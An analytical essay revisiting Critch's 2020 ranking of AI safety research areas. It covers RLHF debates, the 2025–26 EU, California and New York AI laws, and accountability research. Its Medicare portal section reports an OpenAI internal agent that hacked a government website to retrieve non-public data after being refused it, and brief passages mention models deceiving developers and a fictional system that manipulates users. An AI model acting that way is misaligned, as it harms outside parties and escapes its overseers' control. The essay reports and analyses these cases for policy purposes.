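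Accountability's lead is small, and it would tie with interpretability if its neglect score were 6 instead of 7. Its educational value, 3/10, is the lowest of the ten areas, which Critch attributes to how undeveloped the technical work was. Multiplying by educational value too puts interpretability first with 288 and accountability joint fourth with 168. Accountability therefore looks better suited to researchers who already have something to contribute than to those who mainly want to learn.

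### The release threshold

The most disputed scores are those for robustness and preference learning, both 1/10. Critch expects companies to use robustness research mainly to release products sooner, and preference learning to model consumers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements. He argues that alignment research in general also speeds up the release of powerful systems, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

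Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed threshold of reliability. Under that assumption, more research would change when a system is released but not how reliable it is. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its combined reliability and speed are high enough.

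As a made-up example of the difference, suppose reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year, and a research advance adds two points to reliability.

| Release rule | Without the advance | With the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 3, reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 4, reliability 6 |

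The advance leads to an earlier release under both rules, but under Christiano's rule the release moves up by less and the product also becomes more reliable.

Critch replied that he did more or less assume a threshold, because he thinks reliability is the main factor in real release decisions. But he said progress on robustness mostly moves the release "a bit earlier", and that he wasn't telling people to fear this research. His 1/10 therefore reflects doubt that the research does much good more than concern that it does harm.

 

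Christiano's second objection is stronger. Critch uses his million-operations example to raise the question of how to know that a system will stay safe as conditions change, which he treats as a robustness problem. Christiano answered that solving such problems is basically the goal of robustness research. A score of 1/10 is hard to reconcile with the importance Critch gives the question, unless the field is making no progress on it.

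Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that developers would meet most governance demands through the two lowest-scoring areas, preference learning and robustness. A typical demand is for AI systems with some property that is easy to name but hard to define, such as fairness. Developers first have to work out which behaviour counts as fair. They then need a training signal that rewards this behaviour, which much of preference learning provides, and robustness research to make sure the system stays fair in new situations. Shah expected this approach to work within a decade for demands such as preventing language systems from passing themselves off as human.

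Nisan added that better alignment methods can legitimize the demand that companies not sell AI that does things nobody wants, because companies would then know how to build AI that does what people want. Nisan also thought that some tools for groups might require good single/single alignment first, such as an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third.

Shah and Nisan are right by Critch's own theory, since he credits fairness research for doing the same thing. The low neglect score he gives preference learning already accounts for the reply he could make, that companies will pay for it anyway.

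### Preference learning after 2020

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

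Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI and in 2026 joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF eventually. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have made people underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then have been more abrupt once they noticed.

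In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka argued that ChatGPT alone had an effect comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for most of its success. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible if total investment was $200 to $500 billion, and guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka thought the extra $10 billion would speed up progress several times more than ordinary AI investment. Neither the $10 billion estimate nor the one to four weeks isolates the effect of RLHF, because ChatGPT was also free and easy to use.

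A later assessment by Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, is much harsher. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) describes ChatGPT's launch as one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI and argues that alignment researchers helped cause it. Ngo cites an OpenAI experiment in which human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The raters may have favoured the small model partly because it was trained to please them. Ngo also quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

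Ngo and Habryka cite Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that behaved erratically in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF. Habryka's account of how Microsoft trained it relied on another commenter's guesses. If the account is correct, Sydney supports Critch's view that preference learning mattered commercially, but it counts against a fixed release threshold, because Microsoft released the chatbot anyway.

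Critch was therefore right that preference learning would take off and that companies would use it to sell products. The size of the acceleration is still disputed, and Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. *The case for a negative alignment tax* draws the opposite lesson from RLHF, arguing that competition will push companies to adopt a safety method if it also makes AI more capable. That is an advantage if the method prevents the dangerous failures, but the essay expresses doubt that RLHF will keep working as AI becomes more powerful.

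Shah's prediction has also held up fairly well. OpenAI now uses training to reinforce traits such as admitting uncertainty, staying open to correction and applying fair standards consistently, which are the kind of loosely defined properties Shah had in mind. It reports substantial improvement across its models since April 2025. But OpenAI also says society needs to deliberate about which values AI should have. Preference learning doesn't settle that question, which leaves room for the work on group decisions that Critch rates more highly.

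### The forecasts for 2030

Critch predicted that the neglect of preference learning would fall to 0/10 by 2030. The field is active. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) covers RLHF as part of the standard training process for modern language models. The *'preference learning' directory* on Gwern.net lists recent papers on subjects from music to long-form stories.

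However, Critch defines neglect by progress, and important problems remain. *RLHS* (2026) tests AI advisers that help people with shopping, restaurants and online courses. It finds that models trained with ordinary RLHF remain misaligned, but improve when evaluators see a simulation of how the advice would turn out before rating it. A neglect score of 0/10 would be right if it measured commercial interest, but it is too low given the unsolved problems, unless Critch thinks existential safety requires very little progress in this field.

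Critch predicted that interpretability's neglect score would fall from 6/10 to 2/10 by 2030, because companies would need to understand their systems to develop products faster. There is less evidence for this forecast. Ngo praises the early work of Anthropic's interpretability team, but suspects that the company now relies too heavily on AI assistance to track reliably whether its current models are deceiving it. If he is right, much would have to change in four years for the forecast to hold. The forecast also affects the illustrative ranking. With a neglect score of 2/10 in 2030, interpretability would get 16 and accountability 40, but with a score of 5/10 the two would tie.

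## The case for accountability research

For Critch, accountability research makes it easier to hold people or institutions answerable for what machine-learning systems do. It overlaps with the better-known aims of transparency, which lets outsiders look inside a system, and explainability, which gives them an understandable account of its decisions. An investigator usually needs both to work out how a harm happened, but they don't by themselves create accountability. A bank could publish the code of its loan model and explain every refusal, and a wrongly rejected applicant would still have no remedy if nobody had to answer for the error.

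The papers Critch recommends vary widely. One, by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, is about when the law should demand explanations of an AI system's decisions. Another, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, tries to define blameworthiness and intention mathematically. (Critch disagrees with the definitions but is glad that someone is trying.)

Critch's reasons for scoring the area 8/10 come down to five claims, and only the last is mainly technical.

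| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Technology companies are black boxes to society | Description of the law in 2020 |
| Society must become less permissive, as it is with drug companies that handle pathogens | Value judgement |
| Researchers are growing uneasy about black-box models | Observation about attitudes |
| Work on accountability may extend this unease to black-box companies | Prediction about attitudes |
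| Developers can build automated accountability into services that many agents use | Technical prediction |

### Private laboratories and pathogens

Critch wrote in 2020 that a company with enough data and computing power could develop almost any algorithm as long as it kept the work private. His examples included a misaligned superintelligence, a generator of fake news, and tools for predicting and controlling human behaviour. He knew of almost no public rules that prohibited building them or explained how to handle them safely.

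Critch contrasts AI companies with drug companies. By his account, most companies are not allowed to knowingly develop synthetic viruses unless they have shown they can handle them safely. Those that qualify must follow standard safety procedures, and outside auditors check that they do. Nobody would accept a drug company's assurance that it had no plans to release a virus and would write its own safety rules. Critch thinks people should eventually stop accepting such assurances from AI companies, because an accident, malice or poor judgement could release an algorithm that the rest of society is unprepared for.

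The comparison makes the law on biology look more complete than it is. In the United States, federal registration and inspection cover a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the main federal guidelines on genetic engineering bind only institutions that receive certain federal funding. But the comparison still provides a useful checklist for AI law, consisting of permission to develop, standard procedures and independent audits.

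### The law in late 2026

Critch's description of the law is now out of date. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the New York law requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's.

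| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to develop | None, but developers must notify the European Commission of very large models | None | None, but developers must register |
| Safety procedures | General legal duties, with a voluntary code for the details | Large developers write, publish and follow their own | Same as California |
| Independent audits | No routine audits, but the Commission can evaluate models | None, but large developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators | Same disclosure as California |
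| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |

California's SB 53 requires companies to reveal little before they release a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify what they remove.

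The provision closest to Critch's concern covers models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use, by default every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so they make laboratories slightly less opaque to the government but not to anyone else.

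An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation. The enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks.

Some AI companies now voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is real scrutiny, but the companies can negotiate its scope, which a drug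 company can't do with a government inspection.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- On 19 June an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
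- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later.
- On 15 September Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

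Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", and OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The documents suggest two separate failures. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, and for the other 29 days it knew but didn't tell the agency.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. California's reporting rule would probably not have applied, whatever data the agent reached. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the documents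 describe nothing like that. Had the rule applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the breach to report it, until around 27 August, two weeks before the email. The report would also have gone to officials in California, who might not have passed it on to Canberra.

The breach supports Critch's first two claims. A private system without the usual safeguards harmed an outsider before any release, and the outsider depended on the company to discover and disclose the breach.

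### Which demands deserve support

Daniel Filan objected that Critch treats accountability as good by default. In his view, many demands for accountability are unjust and do little for human survival. An industry may capture its regulator, which then is lenient with established companies and too strict with newcomers. Or people who know little about an activity may regulate it without caring about its legitimate uses.

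The main example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Critch called it a very good step despite its flaws, because Europeans can now amend their rules on how companies use data without first having to argue about whether to have any. He wants a similar start on rules for private computing, since AI systems can become highly capable without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself.

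Filan answered that Critch was confusing Europeans with the European Union. A company's board already makes it serve some interests of some people, and EU regulation makes it serve other interests of other people, so the question is whether the change is an improvement. Filan agreed, though, that giving many more people a say over AI companies probably helps with existential safety, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias than insiders.

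Critch replied that he values the GDPR for starting a process in which governments decide how much AI systems may reason about people. Later rules could forbid systems from using personal data to deceive or manipulate. He disagreed with Filan's analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands and shouldn't assume that demands for accountability are usually legitimate.

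Later American law gives each of them some support. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the first RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the state rewrote it to match California's law. A first law can therefore shape later ones, as Critch expected. But New York also copied California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 cites as a basis, warns that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. Both points strengthen Filan's argument that the details of a first step matter.

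The evidence of capture is mixed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. New York's final law is also narrower and less punitive than the version legislators first passed. However, both laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which favors newcomers over established companies.

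### Whether the research is needed

In 2020, Critch saw signs that researchers were becoming less tolerant of black boxes. They were holding conferences on accountability, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. He hoped that people who think about why a model should be accountable would start asking why the company that owns it should be too. He calls this view optimistic and gives no evidence that researchers' attitudes carry over from models to companies.

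Koen Holtman, who used to work for a maker of medical equipment, argued that society could hold AI companies accountable without waiting for accountability research. A company that wants to sell a medical device, including one that contains AI, has to document every step of development and testing. A regulator audits these records and can keep the product off the market. Holtman thought governments could apply the same rules to powerful AI systems that deal with the public, without any technical innovation. He therefore ranked research on accountability, fairness and interpretability lower than Critch did.

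The recent laws mostly support Holtman's view. New York opened a registration website in November 2026, and companies that break the law face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Registration, deadlines and fines require no new science. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and states kept passing AI laws after President Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The breach in Australia has led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027.

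Critch's theory that governance demands are harder to refuse once methods for meeting them exist still explains part of this. In SB 53, California's legislature notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which made it hard to call the requirement impossible. But that precedent came from the companies themselves, and it is hard to see what role accountability research played. Researchers contributed more by developing methods for testing dangerous capabilities, without which the published risk assessments would contain little.

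William_S also asked for demands that really can't be met without more research, and the Medicare breach suggests one. California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time. A stricter law could count from the day the incident happens. Companies could fairly object that nobody can read billions of runs as they occur, but automated monitoring that reliably catches such incidents would remove that objection.

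*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a fictional example in which X-corp's automated testing system has learned to attract users by making them cause problems for each other that only X-corp's products solve. An outside auditor can't work out what the system is doing and finds no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing. Nobody can force X-corp to make the system intelligible, and opponents of the audit say the technology for that doesn't exist. Holtman's paper trail would show whether X-corp had followed its procedures, but perhaps not what its system had learned. The example is a good argument for accountability research, although much of that research would be on interpretability.

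### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Critch's last claim, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, concerns a future in which many agents use AI services, as in the "Comprehensive AI Services" model, where advanced AI takes the form of many specialised services. Automated checks could hold each developer to public safety procedures. Other software could look for dangerous patterns across many systems, such as extreme pollution or resource consumption, and help correct them.

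Language models did badly in an early test of something much simpler. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents and tested whether language models could identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The teams had been answering difficult research questions. An algorithm had assembled all but one of them. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five specialised agents.

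To define responsibility, Zhang and colleagues take a failed run and imagine replacing one agent's mistaken action with a correct one. Everything before it stays the same, and later actions adjust so that they are correct too. If the team then succeeds, the mistake was a "decisive error". If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes each. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion. The researchers then tried three methods with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the original question, the results were:

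| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |

With the whole log as context, the model picks the right agent about half the time, but it finds the exact step less often than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero. Combining two of the methods raised step accuracy on Magentic-One's failures from 7.9% to 12.3% but required much more computation. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not consistently better than GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or January 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

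The methods did better across many failures than on individual ones. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. Similarly, a regulator might learn which product causes the most accidents before anyone can reliably assign blame for a particular accident.

Even perfect accuracy on this test would leave most of Critch's problem unsolved. Its agents worked for one owner on one task, took turns, and left a complete log. Everyone also agreed on what counted as failure. Competing companies act simultaneously, keep their logs private, and may dispute that anything went wrong. Blaming the earliest decisive error makes sense for debugging, but it is an arbitrary way to assign responsibility, because a later party may have had a much better chance to prevent the harm.

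### Sorting risks by who is accountable

TASRA, by Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, addresses responsibility by classifying large-scale harms from AI with a series of yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators. The first "no" determines the type of risk.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
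| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Did they act for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the risk is state weaponization. The scheme covers every possible case, but Critch and Russell point out that to be useful, it must also reveal new risks or suggest remedies.

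One of their multi/multi stories shows both the value of accountability research and a difficulty it faces. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed, and news of the arrests makes its predictions about those people more pessimistic. Each employer and police force can point to a forecast that came true.

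Critch and Russell classify this as diffusion of responsibility. But one group of scientists created the algorithm, so a reader who takes the first question literally could answer yes and classify it as "bigger than expected" instead. The classification matters because the remedies differ. For technology with a bigger impact than its creators expected, Critch and Russell recommend professional standards and systems that limit their own impact. For diffuse harms, they want institutions that can monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, partly through auditable reports on companies' use of computing power. They compare the problem to lead in food, where no single meal does noticeable harm and people rely on a regulator to test for it.

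The American laws of 2025 and 2026 are poorly suited to harms of this kind. They require each developer to report on its own models, and California counts a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. The employers in the story would have nothing to report, and neither would the companies in Critch's production web until very late.
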